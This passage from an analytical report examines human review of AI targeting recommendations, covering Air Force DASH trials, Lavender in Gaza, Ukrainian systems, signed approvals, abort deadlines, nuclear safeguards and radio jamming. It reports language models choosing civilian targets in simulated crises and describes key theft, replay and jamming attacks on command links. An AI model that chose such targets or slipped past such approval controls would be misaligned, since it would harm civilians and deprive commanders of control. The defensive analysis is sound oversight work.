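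The true error rates of military systems are mostly secret. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with three general-purpose language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. All three sometimes chose civilian targets. LLaMA did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation and Gemini 0.90 times, so the choice of model can change the reviewer's workload. The models also tolerated more harm to civilians as a crisis went on. They are older models, not adapted for military use, and Drinkall does not claim that the results predict a fielded system's behavior.

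### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has tested AI recommendations on its own officers in a series called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software companies get about two weeks to build planning tools. Battle managers, who assign aircraft and weapons to tasks, then try the tools in a simulated battle in Las Vegas. In the first sprint, in 2025, the battle managers ran one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the prototypes, according to ExecutiveGov. The Air Force said AI made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes. Some of that gain may come from practice, since the battle managers used the prototypes second.

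DASH 2, in July 2025, was about matching weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). That is 400 times as many plans per minute, but some of the software's plans would not have worked, and the errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of an infrared-guided weapon proposed for a day with cloud and bad weather. To catch that error, a reviewer has to know about both the weapon and the forecast, and think to compare them.

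The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), is more positive. It reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. It also reports that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 for each problem. At ten seconds per solution, one person would need nearly 17 hours to read an hour's output from one company. In practice people would look at the few solutions that the software ranked highest, so the ranking would largely determine what they chose.

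In DASH 3, later in 2025, American, British and Canadian operators tested tools for planning longer sequences of action. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article, reports that people took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their options were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the options from the best tools were viable. Breaking Defense (2026) called this a stark contrast with earlier tests. The result is impressive, but it compares the best software with typical people. The simulation also could not fully include weather, the factor behind Claude's example from DASH 2, so staff added its effects by hand.

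The Air Force combined several tools in a larger trial in May 2026. One captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking and could now do five or six in that time, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026). The analysis was still under way. Another official article, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH*, quotes a scientist who says a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's "cognitive resources", but it gives no figures for speed, accuracy or workload.

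The published results mostly measure how quickly software produces plans and how many of the plans are valid. They omit how often operators noticed an invalid plan before approving it, which is needed to assess human review. The Air Force collected data on workload and teamwork in DASH 2, so it may be able to answer part of that question. One participant in DASH 3 described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and said that this increased her trust, which is useful if she keeps checking the other 20 per cent.

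### Morocco, Gaza and Ukraine

Soldiers report a similar speedup in the field. At African Lion 2026, a US-led exercise in Morocco, officers in Agadir used Maven to direct an attack on a mock battlefield hundreds of miles away. "We did it in three minutes," Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero told CBS News (2026) about one decision, which he said might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A person approved the target and ordered an artillery unit to fire. The three minutes seem to cover the whole decision cycle, so the person may have spent much less time on the decision. Leonguerrero's comparison is an estimate from memory, and reviewers in an exercise have no real civilians to identify.

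The shortest reported review times come from Gaza. In April 2024, the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, a system that they said had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They cited six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man, and had reviewed dozens a day. The sources put the system's error rate at about 10 per cent.

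The Israel Defense Forces replied that they do not use an AI system to identify terrorists. They described their software as a tool for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and Israeli orders. Both accounts could be partly accurate, since officers do not always follow orders. Logs of review times could settle the dispute, but the public has not seen any.

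A hundred checks of 20 seconds take 33 minutes, so if the officer's figures are right, he did not have to hurry to get through the queue. He may have had other duties, but the short reviews look more like the result of a decision about how much checking a target deserved than of a lack of time, so more reviewers would not have fixed the problem.

In Ukraine, Avengers, an AI platform connected to Delta, can identify up to 12,000 Russian assets a week in video from drones and cameras, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. That is about 71 an hour. Reviewing them would occupy two or three people at all times at two minutes each, or twelve people at ten minutes each. This workload is manageable on average across the whole front, but attacks are not spread evenly. Staff shortages also reduce the number of reviewers (c in the queue) as the arrival rate (λ) rises. Frontline units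 are at 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, and one brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week.

The Cipher Brief warns that exhausted analysts may "rubber-stamp" recommendations that they cannot re-examine. Ukrainian officials respond that Avengers filters information for people and does not replace their judgment. The warning is reasonable, but the article offers no measurements of how long operators spend reviewing recommendations or how often they disagree with them.

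Members of Congress heard a similar concern on 16 September 2026 at a hearing of the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told them that an approval button does not demonstrate control. She questioned whether a person supervising several AI systems could recognise a bad recommendation and step in before it did harm. Oliverio reports her saying that AI had shortened decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. Witnesses also described how AI can shape a decision while a person remains formally responsible for it. The Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy lists "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" among its aims, and its 2026 strategy calls for redesigning military work around AI.

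### How infrastructure can protect the time for review

A headquarters can limit how many recommendations it sends for review each hour. If its one reviewer needs three minutes for each, a cap of 16 an hour keeps the average wait at 12 minutes. The software has to hold or drop the rest, and some of those will concern real threats. It should show the commander how many it is holding, so that he can find more reviewers or raise the cap. A record of who raised the cap and how review times then changed would help a later inquiry.

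Sorting cases lets reviewers spend more time on those that need it. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy in their experiment was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and send the uncertain ones to people. A force that promises a human in the loop cannot let the AI decide alone, but it can vary how long people spend on each case. After Minab, it seems safer to base that time on the consequences of a strike than on the software's confidence. A radar in an empty desert might get two minutes, and a building in a town might get 20 minutes and a senior officer. Since the software could misjudge the consequences too, the headquarters should give a random sample of the cases marked for short review the full review.

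Headquarters can also share the work. Suppose two of them each have one reviewer and receive 16 recommendations an hour. With separate queues, the average wait is 12 minutes. If the reviewers share one queue, the wait falls to a little over five minutes, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. But the photographs then have to travel further, and the reviewer who receives them needs authority over the strike and some knowledge of the area. If the network between the headquarters fails, each returns to its own queue, so the commander should plan staffing for outages as well as for normal operation.

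A second reviewer could catch errors the first one missed. If each independently misses 20 per cent of the errors, together they miss 4 per cent. Their judgements are not independent if both look at the same outdated record, or if the second reviewer can see that the first has already approved. The software should hide the first reviewer's answer and ideally give the second a different source, such as a new satellite image. A second review doubles the work, so it makes most sense for strikes with serious consequences.

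Finally, a force can test reviewers' attention by inserting known errors. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by projecting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. A headquarters could occasionally add a fake recommendation to strike a clinic and count how often reviewers reject it. If they reject 80 out of 100, the true rate is probably between about 71 and 87 per cent. This would directly measure whether review works, which a log of approvals cannot do. The tests need a technical barrier that stops a false target from reaching a weapon, even if the reviewer approves it. They also take time. Adding 5 per cent to a load of 19 recommendations an hour brings it to 19.95, almost the officer's limit of 20.

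### The cost of waiting

Slower review can also lead to deaths. A rocket launcher that escapes while its image waits for review may fire on a town an hour later. A fair comparison has to count the people it kills as fully as those killed by mistaken strikes. This is difficult because inquiries can study a building that was hit, but not an attack that a timely strike would have prevented.

The argument for letting weapons fire without individual approval is strongest in air defence. The Cipher Brief cites Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone designed to destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. If 100 drones arrive in ten minutes and one officer takes 15 seconds to review each, she can review only 40. The article argues that requiring approval in such an attack could lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire under rules set in advance,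 and it would keep case-by-case approval for slower, high-stakes decisions. This is persuasive for drones flying at a city, where a mistaken interception usually does less harm than a missed one. It does not apply to a list of buildings, because most of them will still be there after a longer review.

AI might also improve review by taking over routine work. The captain in the May 2026 trial needed nearly an hour for one tasking. If the tool cuts that to ten minutes and his team still does one tasking, the team gains more than 40 minutes to question the plan. If the team does five, it gains almost no extra time for checking. The same software can therefore allow careful review or hardly any, depending on the pace the commander sets. So far, the Air Force has mostly publicized the extra taskings.

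## Sending the decision back: authority, authentication and the power to stop

The officer's answer in the imagined strike has no effect until it reaches the munition. She approved the attack on the launcher at 10:04, and the munition received her approval a minute later. An approval contains so little data that almost any working link can carry it, but it is harder to make sure that the munition acts on her message and on nobody else's.

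### What an approval has to contain

Her approval could have the following parts. The details are invented, but each part prevents a specific failure.

| Part of the message | Example | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | Strike officer, brigade headquarters | Someone without authority approves the strike |
| Target | Vehicle 417, its coordinates and a fingerprint of the photograph | The munition attacks a different vehicle |
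| Weapon | Munition 23 | Several munitions attack on one approval |
| Expiry | 10:12 | The attack takes place after the situation has changed |
| Serial number | 0091 | An enemy transmits an old approval again |
| Digital signature | 64 bytes | An enemy writes or alters an approval |

A label alone can't reliably identify the target, because tracking software can swap the labels of two vehicles that pass each other. A fingerprint, or hash, of the photograph ties the approval to the image the officer saw. It is a short number that software computes from the photograph, and changing a single pixel produces a different number.

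The expiry time limits how old the evidence can be when the munition hits. At 10:12 the first photograph of the launcher would be 12 minutes old. An eight-minute limit on approvals would not have prevented the Minab strike, however, because the database record behind the target was outdated. To limit the age of its evidence, a force has to count from the date of the evidence rather than from approval.

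The signature protects against forgery. The officer holds a private key, a secret number stored on a device such as a smart card, and technicians load the matching public key into the munition before the flight. The device computes the signature from the private key and the text of the message. The munition uses the public key to check that the signature matches the text. If an enemy changes even one digit of the coordinates, the check fails and the munition rejects the message. A 64-byte signature takes about a twentieth of a second to send at 10 kilobits per second, so it is practical to include even on a very slow link.

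A simpler method gives both ends the same secret key. This needs less computing, but an enemy who recovered an unexploded munition might extract the key and forge approvals for every other munition that used it. If the munition held only a public key, the enemy could use it to check approvals but not to forge them.

An enemy who cannot forge a message can still record a genuine one and transmit it again, which is called a replay. If the officer approves one shot at a crossroads by a drone carrying four missiles, a replay an hour later could make the drone fire again when refugees are passing. The drone can prevent this by rejecting any message whose serial number it has already acted on, and the expiry time makes an old recording useless. To enforce the expiry, the drone needs a clock. Many weapons take the time from navigation satellites, but if an enemy jams those signals, an ordinary quartz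 clock can keep time, drifting by only a second or two a day.

Headquarters should also log every approval, refusal and abort, with the evidence on the screen at the time. Without a log, nobody could establish later who approved a strike. Wei and Shu would log the version of the AI model, the rules that the case triggered, what people did and how the action turned out. To make tampering visible, each entry can include a fingerprint of the one before it, so that an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint in the next. Someone who controlled the whole log could recompute every fingerprint, so a second headquarters should hold a copy.

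### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves only that somebody used the officer's key. An enemy soldier could find her card in an abandoned vehicle. Corrupted software on her computer could show her the launcher while sending the card an approval for the farmhouse to sign. A card reader with its own small screen makes this harder by displaying the coordinates before she confirms.

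If she loses the card, the force can revoke her key by telling every receiver to stop accepting it, but a receiver that is out of contact will not receive that instruction. *Toward Space-Based Public Key Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem for satellites, which rely on certificates (signed statements that link a key to its owner). A satellite in low or medium orbit may have to wait up to 24 hours to pass over an approved ground station before it can check whether a certificate is still valid.

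A munition that flies for six minutes cannot wait that long to check whether a key has been stolen. If it has no link for the check, its designers must have chosen in advance whether it accepts an approval that may come from a stolen key or rejects one that may be genuine. Short-lived keys reduce the risk, since a thief can use a one-day key for a day at most, but a unit cut off for two days can no longer approve anything.

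### How software encodes who may approve what

Even if the message really came from the officer, she may not have had the authority to approve that strike. Commanders delegate by type of target, area, time and weapon, and programmers can turn their orders into rules. The usual method, role-based access control, attaches permissions to a job instead of to a named person, so the night shift gains them when it takes over and the day shift loses them. A brigade might use these rules:

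| Role | May approve | May abort |
|---|---|---|
| Drone crew | Nothing | The strike it is watching |
| Strike officer | Attacks on vehicles outside towns | Any strike by the brigade |
| Brigade commander | Attacks on vehicles and most buildings in the brigade's area | Any strike by the brigade |
| Division commander | Attacks near hospitals and schools | Any strike by the division |

More people are allowed to abort a strike than to approve one, because a wrong approval can kill civilians, while a wrong abort usually lets one target escape. Similarly, anyone on a military firing range who sees danger may call a ceasefire. An abort message still needs a digital signature, because otherwise an enemy with a radio could call off attacks by forging aborts.

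Software can apply such rules only to facts in its data. At Minab, a rule that referred strikes on schools to a more senior officer would have had no effect while the database listed the school as a military site. International law also forbids attacks that would cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. No formula determines whether harm is excessive, but the software can require a person of a certain rank to decide, and can record the decision.

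Wei and Shu want no model output to trigger an attack directly, so they put these rules in an "authorization layer" that belongs to the state and is separate from the supplier's AI model. This separation is useful even if the supplier is entirely trustworthy, because a model that could edit the permissions might end up approving its own recommendations.

### When the entitled person is out of reach

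Suppose brigade headquarters loses its network at 10:02, before the officer has answered. The software could hold the recommendation until she reconnects, which protects the people at the farm but may give the launcher time to fire on a town. It could send the case to the division, where officers have more authority but probably know less about the area. It could also pass the case to a deputy, but the commander must have named the deputy before the network failed, because delegating authority also requires a working link.

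In *C2 Enablers*, a 2024 paper for the UK Ministry of Defence, Lucas, Harrison and colleagues argue that command systems will need "reversionary modes", simpler ways of working that a force can fall back on in denied and degraded environments. Wei and Shu write that when a system loses its AI model, stopping everything may be safer than letting everything through, but a force with no alternative remains brittle. A force that loses its reviewer is also brittle if it has no alternative.

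If a deputy takes over too early, two people may control the munition, because the officer may still be working behind the broken link and able to reach it by another radio. One could then approve what the other has refused. Database engineers call this "split brain", and one of their remedies is a lease. Under a lease, the officer's authority would last five minutes at a time, and her headquarters would have to renew it over the network. If the network failed at 10:02, just after a renewal, her authority would end at 10:07. The deputy's would begin at 10:08, to allow for differences between their clocks.

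The lease prevents conflicting orders but makes the deputy wait six minutes, which may be too long for a mobile launcher. A shorter lease reduces the wait, but then brief interruptions will cause the officer to lose her authority more often. Whatever the length, the request should include any earlier refusal. Otherwise staff could try one officer after another until somebody agreed.

### The US Army's security memo

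Software cannot enforce rules about who may approve a strike if it gives every user the same access. An early prototype of the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2) had this flaw, according to an internal Army memo of 5 September 2025 reported by Reuters (BNN Bloomberg, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk,’ U.S. army memo*, 2025). Anduril was building the prototype under a $100 million contract, with partners including Palantir and Microsoft.

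Gabriele Chiulli, the official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote that any authorised user could reach all applications and data, regardless of clearance or need. The system kept no log of what users did with them. It also hosted third-party applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity code vulnerabilities, and three others each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an adversary would gain "persistent undetectable access". He also criticised a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight" (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*).

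Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, described the memo as part of a process for sorting and mitigating vulnerabilities. Army officials said the fixes allowed an exercise on 15 September to go ahead without delay, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua.

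These replies do not contradict the memo. A security review is meant to find faults in a prototype, and ten days is enough to fix some of them. But Palantir's statement covers only its own part of the system, and Chiulli was also worried about the other companies' applications. An exercise that starts on time is weak evidence of security, since an intruder with undetectable access would not have delayed it.

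Human review depends on the missing controls. Access control limits approvals to the people entitled to give them, logs make a wrong approval traceable, and verified software makes it less likely that a program will alter the message before the officer signs it. Anduril reported that soldiers at Fort Carson in Colorado used the prototype to fire 26 live howitzer missions. It is not publicly known whether an intruder could have ordered or changed one of those missions.

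The Army has since described stricter checks, with every application now going through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). In a recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and quarantined it automatically. This is a sensible defence, but a false alarm could quarantine the application that carries abort orders and so remove the reviewer's power to stop an attack. An Army evaluation of a test in early 2026 found the system's data links resilient, although the test did not fully stress them. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) reports that the evaluators left tests of degraded links and a review of system vulnerabilities for later events.

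Security measures can also take up time needed for review. An earlier version of the tablet software made soldiers type long passwords repeatedly, while wearing combat gloves and riding in moving vehicles. Commanders had the suppliers redesign it so that soldiers log in once, while other controls run in the background. But a tablet that stays logged in is more dangerous if its owner loses it. One compromise would be to require a short code before each approval but never before an abort.

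### The deadline for an abort

An approval that arrives late usually wastes an opportunity. An abort that arrives late is worthless. For it to be useful, five periods have to fit into the time that remains before the weapon hits:

time to notice + delay to the human + decision + delay back + time to obey < time to impact

The time to notice is the time between a change at the target and a sensor recording it, which may be long if the camera is pointing elsewhere. The two delays are the latencies of the evidence path and the decision path. The time to obey is how long the weapon needs to turn away or destroy itself at a safe distance.

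In the imagined strike, the tractor appeared two minutes before impact and the five periods came to 90 seconds, which left 30 to spare.

For a faster weapon, the condition is easier to picture as a distance. If the five periods add up to 20 seconds, a missile flying at 250 metres per second covers 5 kilometres, so it must be at least that far from its target when the change occurs. If a bus pulls up when the missile is 4 kilometres away, nobody can save the passengers, even if every person and link works as planned. With the same 20-second delay, the point of no return is 1 kilometre from the target for a loitering munition flying at 50 metres per second and 30 kilometres for a missile flying at 1,500 metres per second.

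*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control in general as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and lists intervening at the wrong time as one of its failures. This framing is useful for the abort because each link could pass its own test while the loop as a whole is too slow.

Speeding up the decision can save more time than speeding up transmission. Suppose the 20 seconds consist of 3 to notice, 1 for the image to arrive, 11 to decide, 1 for the order to return and 4 to obey. Halving both transmission delays saves one second, or 250 metres of flight. A display that highlights the change and cuts the decision from 11 seconds to 6 saves five seconds, or 1.25 kilometres, but this is an improvement only if the officer still understands what she is looking at.

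### Delay by satellite

Satellites often carry both paths when the reviewer is far away. A geostationary satellite, which stays above the same point on the equator, orbits at 35,786 kilometres. An image has to go up to it and down again, and so does the command that answers it. Even with the satellite directly overhead, light needs

4 × 35,786 km ÷ 299,792 km/s ≈ 0.48 seconds

Through a satellite at 550 kilometres, the same four trips take about 0.007 seconds. But a satellite that low can connect only places fairly close to each other. If the reviewer is 12,000 kilometres from the target, the signal must continue through other satellites or cables, which adds at least 0.08 seconds to the round trip, even at the speed of light.

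Published figures for geostationary links are close to this minimum. *UAV Command and Control, Navigation and Surveillance* (2018) gives half a second for a signal from a drone to its control centre and back, while *Internet of Things from Space* (2021) puts the round trip at more than 500 milliseconds. Low-orbit links exceed their theoretical minimum by a much larger factor. In ground tests for *Multi-Connectivity for UAVs* (2026), a link through low-orbit satellites had a round trip of 150 to 200 milliseconds, at least 20 times the light travel time for satellites at 550 kilometres. Processing, queues and handovers between satellites add to the delay, as *Statistical Characterization and Prediction of E2E Latency over LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) explains, and vary from moment to moment. A force should therefore calculate its abort deadline from a bad-case delay rather than the average.

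In the ground tests, the satellite link took a few minutes to reconnect after an interruption, compared with a few seconds for a private 5G network or a radio mesh between aircraft. A few minutes is longer than the imagined officer had to stop the attack.

Crews of remotely piloted aircraft have worked with delays much longer than the signal's travel time. Video from Predator drones over Afghanistan and Iraq took 1.7 seconds to reach crews in the United States, according to ABC News' *Inside the Drone War*. One trip through a geostationary satellite accounts for only about 0.24 seconds of that. The rest probably came from compressing, encrypting and relaying the video. SatNews (2009) mentions a 2-second delay for control by satellite, and a Predator squadron commander cites six seconds in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Division of Labor*. These figures come from different years, and some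 may be one-way delays while others are round-trip.

Delay matters most when something is moving. A truck at 15 metres per second travels 26 metres in 1.7 seconds and 90 metres in six. The lag made moving targets hard to hit, according to a New York Times article that Foreign Policy In Focus quotes. Crews near the runway also used to handle take-off and landing by direct radio because, as U.S. Air Forces Central noted, even a slight delay could cause trouble with the constant small corrections these manoeuvres need.

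Technology has reduced that dependence. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the US Air Force now trains crews to take off and land MQ-9 Reapers by satellite. On 22 December 2022, the manufacturer, General Atomics, tested control of an MQ-9A through low-orbit satellites. The company says this "significantly reduces latency", but gives no figure in its announcement.

A second or two of delay is usually tolerable for an abort, since people often take longer than that to decide. Keeping the link available is harder. Unmanned aircraft rely on "a nearly continuous stream of communications", according to a Pentagon publication summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Unmanned Aerial Systems in Joint Air Operations*. An abort is a single short message, but nobody can predict when it will be needed, so the link has to be ready for the entire flight.

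### Weapons that can receive an abort

Many weapons have no means of receiving an abort after launch. The table gives the usual position for each type, though individual models differ.

| Weapon | Can a person stop it after launch? |
|---|---|
| Artillery shell or unguided bomb | No |
| Fire-and-forget missile, such as the Javelin anti-tank missile | No |
| Laser-guided missile or bomb | Often, by moving the laser spot to empty ground |
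| Missile or drone on a wire or optical fibre | Yes, while the line is intact |
| Cruise missile with a two-way satellite link, such as recent Tomahawks | Yes, by redirecting it |
| Loitering munition with a video link | Often until shortly before impact |
| Ballistic missile | No |

A receiver in a munition adds cost, weight and power consumption, and gives an enemy another way to interfere, so it is reasonable to leave it out of a cheap rocket. But headquarters software that recommends a weapon should show the reviewer whether she could stop it after launch, and until when. If the target is a launcher beside a farm, she might prefer a munition that can turn away, even if a shell would arrive sooner.

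The ability to abort is also useless unless someone keeps checking the target while the missile is in flight. A Tomahawk takes more than an hour to fly 1,000 kilometres, but at Minab a link to the missiles would have helped only if somebody had discovered during the flight that the building was a school.

Even when the weapon has a receiver, the officer may not know whether her abort order arrived. The munition can send a confirmation, but if none comes, either the order or the confirmation may have been lost. Adding more confirmations cannot make both sides certain. If some exchange of messages could, its last message might still be lost, and the sender, not knowing, would have to act the same way whether or not it arrived. The exchange would therefore have to work without that message, and the same argument would remove each earlier message until none remained. Computer scientists call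 this the two generals' problem. In practice, the officer's equipment can repeat the abort order until it receives a confirmation, because a second abort does no harm.

### Nuclear command

Nuclear forces apply the strictest controls to the decision path, because one wrong approval could kill millions of people. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The president proves his identity with a code from a card, and military officers then transmit a short coded order. Launch crews confirm that the order is genuine by comparing part of it with codes from a locked safe.

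Under the *two-person rule*, nobody may carry out a critical step alone. In the underground control centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. This protects against a rogue officer but does little against a mistaken order, because both officers check that the order is authentic and neither examines the reasons for it. A headquarters that required a second signature on AI recommendations would likewise get little protection against mistaken ones if the second person checked only that the first signature was valid.

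Coded locks prevent people who have a weapon from using it without authority. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered such locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe, where allied troops or a rogue unit might otherwise have been able to use them. The weapon will not arm without the right code, and later designs disable it after too many wrong attempts. This protection depends on how the code is handled. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed that for years the launch code for Minuteman missiles was eight zeros, so that crews would lose no time. The US Air Force denied this.

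That dispute reflects a tension in all nuclear command, which the political scientist Peter Feaver called the "always/never" dilemma. The weapons should always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. Stricter locks help with "never", but they would also leave the weapons unusable if an attack killed the people who hold the codes. Britain puts more weight on "always" for its missile submarines. Each carries a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the captain what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the government. Conventional forces face the same choice when they decide whether to block a munition from firing without a valid approval, though failing to fire one does them far less harm.

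An authentic order can still rest on false evidence. On 9 November 1979, American warning computers displayed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Officers checked the radars and satellites directly and found no missiles. If they had not checked, the codes and keys would not have stopped a launch ordered in response to the false warning. Unlike bombers, ballistic missiles cannot be recalled, so the whole review has to take place before launch. A president who wanted to respond before incoming missiles landed might have ten minutes or less for it.

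The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The policy covers the validation of messages from command authorities and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". It goes further than a general promise of human control because it covers the communications as well as the person who receives them. This statement of policy sets no technical standards or penalties.

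The agreement with China is broader but less detailed. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement doesn't define "human control", so an AI system that shaped everything a leader saw during those ten minutes might still comply with it. It also gives neither country a way to inspect the other's command systems.

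## How communications are lost in war

A correctly signed abort order is useless if the munition's radio cannot receive it. Losey (2023) reports in *Military must train to fight when communications break down* that Andrew Metrick of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argued that US forces should assume their communications will fail in places. Watling (2023), in *Supporting Command and Control for Land Forces on a Data-Rich Battlefield*, a study for the British defence institute RUSI, doubts that an enemy could jam every radio over a wide area for long, because the transmitters required are easy to find and strike. He expects constant but uneven disruption, with some links dropping out and others slowing down.

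### Jamming

A jammer transmits noise on the frequency that a receiver is using. The sender's radio works as before, so its operator may notice nothing. In free space, radio power falls with the square of distance, and the ratio of jamming to wanted signal at the receiver is

J/S = (PjGj ÷ PsGs) × (Rs ÷ Rj)²

P is a transmitter's power, G is how strongly its antenna concentrates that power towards the receiver, and R is the transmitter's distance from the receiver. The letters s and j mark the sender and the jammer. Suppose a munition is 10 km from its controller and 1 km from a jammer with the same power and antenna as the controller. The first bracket is 1 and the second is 10, so J/S is 100. The controller would need 100 times as much power just to match the jammer.

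A formula that the American mathematician Claude Shannon published in 1948 gives the most data a noisy channel can carry:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

Here B is the width of the channel in hertz and S/N is the ratio of signal to noise, with jamming counted as noise. On a 10 MHz channel with a signal 100 times stronger than the noise, the limit is about 67 Mbit/s. When the jammer raises the noise to 100 times the signal, the limit falls to about 0.14 Mbit/s. Live video at 5 Mbit/s could not pass, but a 100-byte text message could, in about 6 milliseconds. Real radios do worse than this limit, and one that cannot slow down and spread its message across the channel may lose the connection completely.

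The effect on human review depends on where the receivers are. The munition's receiver picks up orders, and a receiver next to the controller picks up the munition's video. A jammer just beyond the munition is 11 km from the controller. If the transmitters are equally powerful, J/S at the controller is about 0.8 and the data rate is limited to about 11 Mbit/s, which is enough for video. The officer might then clearly see the tractor pulling up beside the launcher but be unable to send the munition new orders.

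Jamming also gets worse as a weapon approaches a defended target. This table assumes a jammer at the target, 20 km from the controller, and ignores other noise:

| Distance flown | J/S at the munition | Limit for orders on a 10 MHz channel |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 0.11 | 33 Mbit/s |
| 10 km | 1 | 10 Mbit/s |
| 15 km | 9 | 1.5 Mbit/s |
| 18 km | 81 | 0.18 Mbit/s |
| 19 km | 361 | 0.04 Mbit/s |

The communications link is weakest near the end of the flight, when it would have to carry any late abort command. A test at the launch site would not reveal this weakness.

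In May 2023, RUSI researchers estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month and that Russia had at least one major electronic-warfare system for every 10 km of front. The drone figure includes all losses, including drones that Russian troops shot down, so it is an upper bound on the number lost to jamming. It also predates the drones that trail an optical fibre, which radio noise cannot jam.

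### Terrain, water and overloaded networks

Most battlefield radios need a nearly clear line between their antennas, and the curve of the Earth eventually blocks it. Over smooth ground, the range in kilometres is about 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antennas in metres. With a 10-metre mast at headquarters, a munition flying at 100 metres can stay in contact out to about 54 km. If it flies at 20 metres to avoid radar, the range falls to about 31 km. In the imagined strike, the headquarters was 40 km away, so a munition without a relay would lose its link on descending below about 43 metres. A ridge could block the link much sooner.

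Seawater absorbs most radio signals within a few metres, so underwater vehicles communicate by sound, which travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second. Over 100 km, a question and its answer take more than two minutes to travel. Acoustic links also have low data rates. At one kilobit per second, a small 100-kilobyte photograph takes more than 13 minutes to send. Very-low-frequency radio can reach a submarine just below the surface, but it carries only text, slowly and in one direction. To reply by radio, the submarine has to raise an antenna or release a buoy, which may give away its position.

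A force can also overload its own network. Watling warns that the volume of battlefield data is growing faster than the capacity to move it, and he would give urgent traffic, such as the track of an incoming missile, priority over routine reports. Photographs awaiting human review could be among the messages delayed. Soldiers can also carry only a limited number of batteries, and relaying large files for other units drains them, so a relay may lose power partway through a battle without any enemy interference.

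### Satellites that fail or refuse service

On the evening of 24 July 2025, Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, failed worldwide for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that it was down along the whole front, according to Polskie Radio's *Ukraine says Starlink outage crippled frontline comms for 2.5 hours* (2025). Units delayed missions or flew them without video. They also used strike drones for reconnaissance, according to Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink’s global outage hit its military communications* (2025).

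The Starlink outage happened without enemy action. *Starlink back online overnight* (Protz, 2025) reports that a SpaceX vice president blamed a failure of the internal software that runs the core network. If this had been the only interruption that year, Starlink would have been available 99.97 per cent of the time. Every unit lost the service at the same moment, so none could use a neighbour's link. A planner who saw only the availability figure might instead expect a few scattered gaps.

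SpaceX can also refuse service. Russian forces had been guiding drones with illegally imported Starlink terminals. The Insider's *No connection* reports that by 31 January 2026 a new restriction blocked signals to terminals in Ukraine moving faster than 90 km/h, and that a whitelist of approved terminals followed. After SpaceX began enforcing the list on 4 February, Ukrainian listeners heard a Russian soldier shout that images were no longer going through. Rzeczpospolita's *Tak rosyjscy żołnierze narzekali na wyłączenie Starlinków* quotes a Ukrainian reconnaissance operator who saw Russian artillery fire and drone attacks drop sharply that day. Ukraine retook about 200 square kilometres in the following days. But the Russians were also complaining about the messaging service Telegram, so the loss of Starlink may not explain the whole gain.

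On 14 October, Ukraine's drones began losing their connection to Starshield, the military version of Starlink, at speeds above 160 km/h. The threshold fell to 60–80 km/h the next day and rose again a day later, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). Drone units reported a second period of limits from 10 November. Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on* describes connections that sometimes held at 200 km/h and at other times failed even at low speed. In Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*, military sources said that some missions had suffered extremely high losses and that commanders had cancelled others.

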